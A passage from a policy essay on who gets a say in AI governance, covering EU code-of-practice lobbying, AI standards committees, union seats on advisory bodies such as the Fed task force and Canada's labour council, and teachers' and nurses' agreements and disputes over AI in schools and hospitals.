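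*Hearing, not heeding* (Love, 2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and separated changes in the binding text from what agencies wrote in the preamble. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

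This finding doesn't contradict Yackee and Yackee. Wealthy commenters may get both more answers and more changes, and the remaining third of citations is substantial. But Love's result is a good reason to distrust an agency that offers a long list of cited comments as proof that it listened. The share of all comments that lead to a change is probably even smaller, since agencies don't cite every comment they receive.

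Groups with little money can improve their chances of influencing rules by commenting as a coalition. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A nurses' union, a patients' charity and a hospital association could form one with just a few meetings. Other methods are more expensive. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) found that groups with former agency officials on their staff have more success with their comments. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, suggests that mass campaigns work mainly when they bring in members of Congress, who side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

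### The European code of practice

Outsiders can do more in a drafting group than through a comment, because they can respond to several versions of a text and talk to the people writing it. The European Union used this method for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. The voluntary code explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Commission), companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

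Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Organisations and individuals could apply to join from 30 July to 25 August 2024, almost entirely in August, when many Europeans are on holiday. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting in September, according to *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, says nearly 400 organisations were approved. The first draft drew 354 written submissions.

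Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs because, according to the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (European Commission, 2024), the code is mainly addressed to them. The first workshop took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft. *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes that draft as based on this workshop and on an open written consultation that received almost 430 submissions. The working groups discussed the text only afterwards, from 18 November. Before the first draft, therefore, only the developers had been able to talk to the chairs as well as write to them.

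In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained about this arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on lobbying papers and interviews, some of them anonymous. They reported that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations invited to the developers' workshops. Other participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where people voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or comment in writing during the meetings. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were possible.

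The Commission denied any bias. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to take part "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which offered developers workshops in addition to the meetings open to all. The Commission had also promised, in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (European Commission, 2024), that participants would receive minutes of the workshops, but the campaigners' sources said that the minutes never came.

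A better defence is that the code needed the developers. They know which tests are practical, and a voluntary code that none of them signs protects nobody, as a civil society participant admitted in the campaigners' report. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. These are good reasons to hold workshops with developers, but they don't explain why civil society organisations had to wait until the third draft for theirs.

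The text moved in the companies' direction. In lobbying papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words for taking "large-scale, illegal discrimination" off the list of risks that developers must assess. The third draft made it an optional risk. A duty to check the copyright status of data obtained from others became a duty to make reasonable efforts to get information. Corporate Europe Observatory treats these changes as successful lobbying, and the identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated. But the workshops may not have caused the changes, because the companies were also lobbying national governments, the US government was pressing the Commission, and the Commission itself wanted lighter rules. Access also didn't guarantee agreement, since Meta was invited to the workshops but refused to sign the final code in July 2025.

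The process became less open toward the end. After the last round of comments in March 2025, the chairs revised the text in private. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. If so, those companies could object to wording that the other participants had not seen.

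Campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The lead consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. According to the campaigners' sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. With 354 submissions, that gives the consultants some influence, because a point left out of the summary may never reach a chair. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, cautioned that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

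Mistakes at the drafting stage are hard to correct later. According to the European Ombudsman, a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to sometimes excuse developers from keeping information on energy use that the AI Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. On that view, even an elected politician who missed the drafting, or lost the argument there, cannot change individual clauses later.

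### The committee that writes the standards

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. If a system meets an official European standard, the law presumes that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, which their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is doing. The topics include risk management, data quality and human oversight, so the committee's members help decide how closely an employer must watch a hiring system.

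JTC 21's members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, from the EU countries and several neighbours. Each body can send experts, and people who want to take part normally apply to their national body. US companies can take part through their European subsidiaries. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the people on the committee worked for companies or consultancies, and far fewer came from civil society. The group is a critic of industry, and it counted consultants with companies even though some consultants have public clients.

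The cost of taking part could produce such a majority even if nobody planned to keep others out. Some national bodies charge for a seat, but the larger expense is an expert's time, since a standard takes years of meetings and many drafts. A developer can make this part of an engineer's job, while a charity has to raise the money or rely on a volunteer. The committee also works by consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest keeps up its opposition, and someone who can afford only every third meeting will struggle to keep up an objection.

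Engineers from industry are useful on such a committee because they know what a company can measure and what a test would cost. But how much error to allow in a hiring system is partly a question of fairness, on which engineers have no special authority. The European Ombudsman has been examining how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in AI standard-setting, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

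Pressure to finish has made broad participation harder. The standards were due in 2025 but ran late. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts complete the most delayed drafts. A small group can write faster, but organisations that can spare only one person are less likely to be represented in it.

The EU pays part of the costs of European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. These organisations can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but only national standards bodies can vote. If the European Trade Union Confederation objects to a standard for hiring software, it has to persuade national delegations to vote against it.

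## Seats for workers and their unions

In European AI standards work, trade unions can comment but cannot vote. The usual argument for giving labour a stronger position is that workers bear some of the harms of AI, know how the systems behave in use, and can make a policy work or fail. Each of these reasons supports a slightly different arrangement.

A company that automates a task keeps much of the saving, while the people who used to do the task may lose hours, pay or their jobs. Six Democratic senators raised this concern with the US Federal Reserve in August 2026, writing that even partial automation could affect millions of jobs (*Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs*, Senator Warnock's office, 2026). The risk to workers is a good reason to let them influence policy, but it doesn't explain why unions in particular should have a seat, since AI also burdens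 patients, tenants and people who live near data centres.

One argument for giving workers a seat is that they know how technology affects their work. A manager may see that a scheduling program has cut overtime without seeing that staff now spend an hour a day correcting it. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO told Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, that developers should "get workers in the lab" and design workplace technology with the people who do the work. A government could collect much of this knowledge by surveying workers without involving unions, but an employee may hesitate to tell officials that the boss's new system doesn't work. A union official has less to fear because the boss can't fire them.

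The last step is about cooperation. Staff who distrust a system can ignore its output, work around it or strike, and a union that helped to write the rules has some reason to defend them to its members. Only this step clearly calls for a representative member, because a labour economist can tell a council what workers are likely to accept but can't commit them to anything.

### How a tripartite body works

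A tripartite body gives seats to government, employers and unions. The best known is the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, founded in 1919. Each of its 187 member states sends four voting delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government nominates all four, but it must agree the employer and worker delegates with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Delegates vote individually, so France's worker delegate can vote against the French government.

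The conference usually takes two years to write a convention, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. ILO staff first survey national laws and ask governments what they want. A committee of governments, employers and workers then debates a draft at one conference and a revised draft at the next, and the full conference votes. A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. Governments hold half the votes and employers and workers a quarter each, so the two groups can't pass a convention without government support. If everyone votes, a text that every employer opposes can still pass with the support of every worker and five in six governments. Employers and workers therefore spend much of their time trying to persuade governments.

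The ILO put standards for platform work on the agenda of its 2025 and 2026 conferences, including standards for the automated systems that assign jobs to couriers and suspend their accounts. At the 2025 conference, the employers' group wanted only a non-binding recommendation, but the committee chose a convention accompanied by a recommendation.

In Spain, the labour ministry opened talks on delivery platforms in October 2020 with the two largest union federations and the two main employers' associations. They reached agreement in March 2021, and the government turned it into law that May. The law presumes that delivery riders are employees. It also gives elected worker representatives in any company, not only delivery platforms, the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect hiring, dismissal or working conditions. The employers' associations had accepted the text,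 which made it harder for business as a whole to attack. Glovo, a large delivery platform, nevertheless kept using self-employed riders and announced only in December 2024 that it would stop.

### The Federal Reserve's task force

The US Federal Reserve did not use this model for its task force on productivity and jobs, one of five that its chair, Kevin Warsh, announced in June 2026. According to the Fed's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), the task force will assess the economic impact of AI and other general-purpose technologies "to inform the Federal Reserve's policy judgments". On 9 July the Fed named three leaders: Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist already on the White House's science council; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's Xbox business.

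Senators questioned Warsh about them at a hearing six days later, as FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026) reports. Tina Smith of Minnesota asked who would offer working people's perspective, such as a labour leader or a labour economist who knew about wage stagnation. Warsh replied that Jones had long studied what technology shocks do to labour markets, "both the good and the bad". He added that the task force would only make recommendations for him and 18 colleagues to weigh, and that he expected it to hear from people whose work AI will affect.

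At a press conference on 29 July, he said he wanted each task force to have its own "family fight" between people who disagreed. The six senators applied this standard to his task force in their August letter, arguing that three people with ties to the same industry could not really disagree. They wanted him to add workers' representatives before the task force made any recommendations. A Fed spokesperson told Bracken that the bank planned to respond.

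In mid-November, Saphir and Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*, listed the same three known members and observed that all of them came from the tech world. The task force held a conference in San Francisco on 16 November, the only public event that any of the five task forces had scheduled. In the programme, *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), the San Francisco Fed promised "input from a wide range of stakeholders". Of the 13 listed speakers besides the Fed's own officials, seven worked for companies, one ran a non-profit health system, four came from universities and a think tank, and one was Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary. The programme listed no union affiliation for any of them. One of the academics, Cecilia Rouse, is a labour economist, which partly met Smith's request, but Rouse took part for only 45 minutes and not as a member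 of the task force.

Some of the executives' claims would have been more useful if a worker had been there to respond. Erik Wexler, who runs the health system, said AI tools that transcribe appointments save some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). A hospital union could have told the Fed whether those doctors now go home earlier or see more patients, and what happened to anyone who used to type up the notes. Max Levchin of the lender Affirm said AI had made his engineers five times more productive, but forecasting employment also requires knowing how many engineers Affirm will want.

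Andreessen's own contribution was less promotional than his critics might have expected. He predicted that both "utopians" and "doomers" would be disappointed, because regulation and weak competition prevent rapid change in health care, education and housing, and he acknowledged that the economy might continue to stagnate. But he still presented rules mainly as obstacles. A nurse or teacher on the task force might have replied that some of those rules protect patients and pupils, and the report would then have had to address that point.

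Warsh's strongest defence is that others will make the policy decisions. Two Fed governors, Lisa Cook and Michael Barr, have publicly warned that AI could raise unemployment or cause "serious short-term disruptions" in the job market, so the people who set interest rates already disagree about AI's effect on jobs. That makes the task force's membership less decisive than the senators implied. Membership still matters, though, because policymakers who start from a report tend to argue about what is in it. Warsh asked for all five reports by the end of the year but has cautioned that some may be late.

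### Canada's labour council

Canada gave unions their own council, the Artificial Intelligence and Labour Advisory Council. Twelve unions sit on it with the minister for AI, Evan Solomon; the secretary of state for labour, John Zerucelli; and Senator Hassan Yussuff, a former president of the Canadian Labour Congress. CUPE, the public employees' union, mentions no employers in its description of the council, so the council appears to lack the employers that a tripartite body would include alongside unions and government.

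CUPE used the first meeting to ask for changes to Bill C-36, which would set the privacy rules for workers in federally regulated industries such as ports, airlines, railways and banks. Besides the bans on emotion recognition and automated dismissal, the union wanted the bill to prohibit continuous surveillance and any monitoring of workers on breaks, after hours or in places like washrooms. It also asked that employers negotiate with the union when AI will affect jobs or working conditions, and that the government improve employment insurance for people who lose their jobs.

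A single union member of the prime minister's National Council on AI, sitting with 12 others, would probably struggle to cover a remit that runs from computing infrastructure to democracy. The labour council deals only with workplace rules, and the minister who leads on AI policy attends. Culture also has its own council, so the government has not singled labour out for separate treatment.

One disadvantage is that the labour council is unlikely to discuss how to get more businesses using AI, which the National Council will advise on. Decisions about subsidies, national champions and the pace of adoption will affect more jobs than the rules on cameras in washrooms, and unions will probably hear about them late. Another is that employers have no seats on the labour council. When a union asks for a duty to negotiate, nobody present can say what it would cost or offer a smaller concession instead,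 as employers' associations could in Spain. Ministers then have to discuss that with businesses separately.

NUPGE, another public-sector union federation, argued that workers get the most effective say at the bargaining table rather than on advisory bodies, which means making it easier to form a union. In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (NUPGE, 2026), published in June, it noted that the strategy refers to "workers and professionals helping shape how AI is adopted in their workplaces" but contains nothing on strengthening labour law. An advisory council can recommend stronger labour law but is a poor replacement for it.

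The separate labour council probably gives unions more influence over workplace rules than a seat on the national council would, and less over everything else. Bill C-36 offers a fairly good test of the claim about workplace rules, because the requests are specific and anyone can compare them with the text that Parliament passes. The government could easily give unions more influence over other issues by letting the labour council send one of its members to the national council.

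### What happens when workers take part

There is no good study of what a union seat on a government's AI council achieves. The nearest evidence comes from workplaces, where researchers have studied the question since the 1940s.

*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948) describes an early experiment by Lester Coch and John French at a pyjama factory in Virginia. Workers there resented changes to their jobs, and output usually fell afterwards. Coch and French compared three ways of introducing similar changes. Managers simply explained the new method to a group of 18 pressers. Their output stuck at about 50 units an hour, against a standard of 60, and 17 per cent of them quit within 40 days. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help work out the new method and piece rate. They reached 61 units an hour in two weeks, and none of them quit. In two smaller groups, everyone took part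 in the design, and output rose to about 14 per cent above its old level.

These large effects come from very small groups, and the 17 per cent is three people. French and two colleagues repeated the experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory and found no difference in output. The Virginia result is still suggestive, because the folders took part through representatives, as workers on a council would.

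Later research is larger in scale but finds less. Much of it concerns works councils, which are committees elected by all employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), by Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes, combined a 2016 survey of establishments with employment records. Workplaces with a council had significantly less digital technology than similar ones without. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, which may mean that councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain and are warier of other technology.

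Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini got a more favourable result in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023). In their sample of over 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data analytics. Both studies report correlations. Firms with councils tend to be older and bigger, and statistical controls may not fully account for this.

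Two changes in the law allow a better comparison, though they concern seats on company boards (codetermination). In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring new small stock corporations to give workers a third of their supervisory board seats, but kept the requirement for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded shortly before and after the change. They found that worker seats had no detectable effect on wages or labour's share of income, and if anything increased investment. Finland introduced worker representation in firms with at least 150 employees in 1991. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that this had no effect on how many people quit, improved job quality slightly at most, and slightly raised productivity and firm survival. Their interviews suggested that the representatives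 mostly helped information circulate and gained little power.

Firms innovate less when unions have the power to bargain. In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017), Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared US firms where a union narrowly won a workplace election with firms where it narrowly lost. Three years later, firms where the union had won produced 8.7 per cent fewer patents, and the quality of their patents, measured by citations, was 12.5 per cent lower. The comparison assumes that chance decides close elections, but Brigham Frandsen has found signs that it doesn't always, since both sides can challenge individual ballots.

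An advisory seat is much more like a worker's seat on a Finnish company board than a US bargaining unit, because its holder can inform and object but can't withhold anything. Its effects are therefore likely to be small, so one seat for a union member is unlikely to hold up a country's technology, as some fear, or to change how employers use it, as others hope.

### Whom unions speak for

Unions represent a minority of workers in many countries. About one employee in ten belongs to a union in the United States and about three in ten in Canada, compared with around two thirds in Sweden. Most of the people whose jobs AI may change, including nearly all professional programmers, are not among the AFL-CIO's 15 million members. Brady cites a Gallup poll in which almost 70 per cent of Americans supported unions, but people who approve of unions may not want one to speak for them.

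In some countries, unions act for many more workers than their members. In France, only about one worker in ten is a union member, but collective agreements cover nearly all workers. Spain ranks its unions by the seats they win in workplace elections, in which non-members can vote, and uses that ranking to decide which unions negotiate with the government. The United States has nothing comparable. A US government that wanted to hear from non-union workers would have to add seats for organisations such as those for gig drivers or freelancers, which often have weaker mandates than unions. Excluding unions as well would leave even more workers unrepresented.

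A second objection is that unions protect existing jobs at everybody else's expense. American dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract they won bars fully automated terminals until 2030. If automation would have made ports cheaper to run, importers and their customers are paying to keep those jobs. A union on an AI council might well recommend similar protection for translators or call-centre staff.

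Unions might use a seat to seek protection for jobs, but an advisory body has no power to grant it, and the dockworkers got their clause by closing the ports. Companies also recommend what suits them, and governments still seat them for their expertise. Some union demands, such as a ban on watching employees in washrooms, have little to do with keeping jobs. The objection is a good reason to seat consumers alongside unions, but a weaker reason to exclude both.

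Unions also disagree with one another about data centres. The building trades are "already reaping benefits" from them, according to *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026). In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the building of data centres until federal safeguards exist. National Nurses United, the Association of Flight Attendants and the American Association of University Professors support it, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026).

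Arria reports that some union leaders who have embraced AI face resistance from the rank and file. The AFL-CIO has partnered with Microsoft since December 2023 on training and policies for responsible AI, and some teachers' unions have their own agreements with AI companies. Such partnerships can teach unions how the technology works, but a government looking for a labour member without ties to the industry, as the six senators were, then has to ask the unions the same questions it asks the professors.

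Companies are no more united than unions, and nobody proposes to exclude them for it. Disagreement among unions is a problem mostly when all of labour has to share one seat. On workplace surveillance, where unions broadly want limits, one member could probably speak for most of them. On data centres, where unions disagree, a council would need at least two labour members, and it would learn more from their disagreement than from a compromise a federation had worked out beforehand.

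## Teachers and health workers

Like other workers, teachers and nurses have jobs to protect, and many belong to unions. They also owe duties to pupils and patients, who had no say in buying the AI software. A teacher must keep pupils' records private, and a nurse must act in the patient's interest even when the software recommends something else. Teachers and nurses are often the first to notice when a tool interferes with those duties.

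### In the classroom and on the ward

In July 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a version of its AI model free to verified teachers in US schools. In *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*, Reimers describes being excited about the offer until seeing one of the company's examples, in which a teacher uploads a class roster, diagnostic data, attendance records and notes. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a school generally needs a parent's consent before it gives identifiable records to an outsider. It can make an exception for a contractor under its control, but a teacher who signs up alone can't make that arrangement for the district.

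According to Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who uploaded student work might break the law unless their district had also approved it. Anthropic promised never to train its models on teachers' conversations, but it seems to have thought less about who may share a pupil's record. Many teachers learn this from their district's privacy training.

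Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it would have raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital does before using the model. The company later revised the model.

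Nurses have to act on such alerts. In 2023 Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the Wall Street Journal about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does. Beebe was sure the patient didn't have sepsis, but hospital rules allowed a nurse to override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she expected to face discipline for a wrong call. She therefore drew blood, which carries a small risk of infection, and the alert turned out to be wrong.

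The Michigan researchers needed thousands of records to work out the miss rate, which no nurse could have done from one ward. But their data could not show that a hospital's rules might push a nurse to follow an alert she thought was wrong. An official deciding how hospitals should use these models needs both kinds of information.

### From advice to contracts

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has about 1.8 million members, including teachers, nurses and public employees. At first it sought influence over AI mainly by giving advice that no company was obliged to follow. Its president, Randi Weingarten, spoke at the first of Schumer's Senate forums in 2023, and in 2024 the union published nine principles for using technology in schools.

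In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced a National Academy for AI Instruction to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Three AI companies promised to fund its $23 million budget. CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI* reports $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic for the first year. Weingarten compared the academy to the training centres that the carpenters' union runs with employers.

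The companies expected something in return. In Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025), a Microsoft manager said the companies would use teachers' feedback to improve their products. Kathleen Day, who lectures at Johns Hopkins University's business school, asked "Who's training who?", because teachers who explain how they would use a tool give its developer valuable information. Fortune (2025) described a second benefit, the chance to win over students as the companies compete for the market.

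By May 2026 the union wanted limits on AI as well as influence over it. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) contrasts Weingarten's new plan with the "seat at the table" the union had sought a year earlier. The plan would ban companion chatbots for students under 16 and, in elementary schools, AI tools that pupils use directly, such as digital tutors. It also calls for a tax on large technology companies. Weingarten complained that the academy's funders had been slow to accept its privacy standards because doing so would require them to change their products.

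Microsoft was the first company to accept the standard. Its president, Brad Smith, signed it with Weingarten on 7 September 2026, and they announced it two days later. Anthropic followed on 10 November. The union had no legal power to make either company sign, but both had reasons to want its approval. New York City's schools had just banned student use of AI for a year in most grades, and Smith said that people needed confidence in the technology their children might use at school.

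### What the companies agreed to

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), the signed text, has ten principles. The table lists the main duties in the Microsoft version and the most important exceptions.

| Subject | The company's duty | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Never use student or educator data to train or improve AI models | It may use such data to improve safety and security tools |
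| Tracking | No keystroke logging, face or voice data, or long-term profiles | A district can approve exceptions in writing; two public-speaking tools are exempt |
| Deletion | Erase data from active systems within 180 days of a district's request | Legal duties and safety investigations can delay this |
| Decisions | Leave room for human review or approval | The academy teaches educators not to let AI grade work unreviewed; this rule binds them, not the software |
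| Companions | No features designed to create emotional dependence | None |
| Data breaches | Tell the district within 72 hours | The first notice may be incomplete |
| Fairness | Pay for an independent study of how the products serve different groups of pupils | Districts can't enforce this duty |

The company may also use "telemetry" (technical data about how people use a product) to improve that product, but not to train generative models, and it must first remove anything that could identify users. Sparks points out that AI models can often re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining details such as writing style and family events, though no one has yet tested this on student data.

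The principles bind a company only in its dealings with customers that have opted in, which any US school district can ask to do. K-12 Dive reports that districts can add the terms to existing Microsoft contracts from 1 November without renegotiating them. Anthropic's agreement may go further. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which relies on the union's press release, it applies automatically to existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. The union puts the number of schools in the thousands. But the National Academy for AI Instruction text that Anthropic signed also refers to customers that have opted in, so a cautious district would get the terms written into its own contract.

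The standard covers only products that a company designs and markets mainly for education, and that people use under an agreement between the company and a school body. It excludes general-purpose office, communication and search software, even when a school pays for it. It also seems to exclude teachers who sign up for Claude for Teachers without a district agreement, so they would have to rely on Anthropic's ordinary terms.

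A district that has put the terms into its contract can cancel if the company fails to fix a serious breach, and it can seek damages. The academy and the AFT must first discuss a breach with the company and give it reasonable time to fix the problem. If that fails, they can expel the company from the standard and announce the expulsion, normally after giving it five business days to comment. They can, however, go to court immediately to stop ongoing serious harm. Parents cannot enforce the agreement themselves. The agreement lasts two years and a company can leave with 60 days' notice, but the bans on selling the data and training on it are permanent.

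These contract terms are much stronger than advice and stronger than the White House accord, which creates no legal duty. But they are weaker than a law because a district has to know about them, ask for them and be willing to sue. High-poverty districts were already behind in training teachers to use AI, according to a RAND survey that Chalkbeat cites. They may also be the last to ask for better contracts.

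### Praise, and two complaints

Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026) reports that Fairplay, a US group that campaigns against marketing to children, praised the unions but argued that Congress and the states should have acted first. The unions largely agree. In *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, Modan (2026) reports that Weingarten hopes the safeguards will one day be "embedded in law". The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that states and the federal Education Department could already take some action without new legislation, using their purchasing and oversight powers.

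Better contracts would not satisfy some critics. More than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium on AI in schools that April, according to Fortune (2026). Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, supported both the Microsoft agreement and New York's ban. He wanted trained teachers to examine the tools before the city considered lifting the ban.

The other complaint is that a union can't bargain freely with AI companies if it takes their money. When the AFT announced the academy, the technology critic Audrey Watters called it less an academy than a "storefront" because it would teach people to use Microsoft's tools, according to The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025). *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which is generally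 hostile to union leaders, says that no educators in the union voted on the Microsoft agreement. It also argues that excluding general-purpose software leaves out the products that schools use every day.

The union responds that it set the conditions. Rob Weil, its research director, told The 74 that developers "don't get to engage with us" unless the training favours no company's tools. In May 2026 Weingarten said the funders had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. Her plan that month is better evidence of the union's independence than either statement, because it proposed taxing the donors and keeping their products away from young children, which a union under their control would be unlikely to do.

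The conflict of interest is more serious in enforcement than in negotiation, because Microsoft promised more than half of the academy's budget and the academy may one day have to announce that Microsoft has broken its commitments. The AFT can act in the academy's place, and districts can sue without either of them, so a breach could still be punished. But districts have less expertise than the academy, which is supposed to review the companies' audit reports. The union's own May plan asked the federal government for teacher training independent of AI developers. If Congress paid for the academy, the union could enforce the standard without that conflict.

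### Two advisers on health AI

No national health union has a comparable agreement with the main AI developers. Much of the advice on AI in American medicine has come from expert bodies, and two of them give industry very different roles.

Hospitals, universities and technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, started the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private non-profit, in 2021. By 2025 it had about 3,000 member organisations, from start-ups to large hospital systems. Members work on voluntary guidance for developing, testing and using medical AI. In September 2025 CHAI published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. Because hospitals care about accreditation, they may come to feel that they have to follow this voluntary guidance.

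In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and other US officials criticised the coalition in Politico. They said it did not speak for the government and accused it of favouring large incumbents over start-ups. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that it was not a regulator and that many of its members were start-ups.

Anderson's reply is relevant but incomplete, because a start-up can belong to the coalition and still lack the staff to attend its working groups, as with the standards committees in Europe. The coalition had also planned a network of laboratories to test medical AI. House Republicans objected in 2024 that companies and hospitals with their own AI products might end up judging their competitors. That is a real conflict of interest, but it would be evidence of capture only if the coalition had shifted official rules in the incumbents' favour.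 The officials' hostility suggests that its influence over federal policy was limited by then.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the government agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, created the Digital Health Advisory Committee in October 2023 to advise on digital devices, including those that use AI. The committee's charter provides for nine core voting members, whom the agency selects for their expertise. One of them may be a person identified with consumer interests. The agency can add temporary voting members for a particular meeting. An industry representative may take part but has no vote, as on the FDA's drug committees.

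A developer can therefore help write the coalition's guidance, but on the FDA's committee its representative can only try to persuade the members who vote. The committee's scope is narrower, though. It considers questions from the FDA, such as how to judge devices built on generative AI (November 2024) and AI devices for mental health (November 2025). The FDA doesn't review every tool that affects patients, and Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Neither body guarantees a seat to a nurses' or doctors' organisation, and the doctors on the FDA's committee serve as individual experts.

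### What nurses and doctors have obtained

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, wants nurses to have the right to override AI when their own judgement differs, and to bargain over its introduction. In 2024 it surveyed more than 2,300 nurses. Among those whose employers used software to score how much care patients needed, 69 per cent said the scores differed from their own assessments. The union opposes much of this software and chose whom to ask, so the figure may be too high for nurses in general. The survey also doesn't show whether the scores or the nurses' assessments were more accurate.

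Nurses have won some protections through bargaining. In January 2026 almost 15,000 of them went on strike at three private hospital systems in New York City, with limits on AI among their demands. The contracts that ended the strike included safeguards on the use of AI. As with the teachers' agreements, a union can enforce these safeguards, but they apply only to the employers that signed.

The American Medical Association wants doctors to take part in designing and evaluating AI, and it doesn't want them to be liable for a developer's mistakes. It also wants limits on insurers' use of AI to refuse payment. The California Medical Association sponsored a state law, in effect since January 2025, that bars insurers from letting an algorithm alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision.

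Other laws protect the professions more directly. In 2025 Oregon barred AI systems from using titles such as "registered nurse", and Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, supported the therapy law. Both laws may benefit patients, but they may also benefit nurses and therapists by limiting competition from AI.

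### Can a profession capture a regulator?

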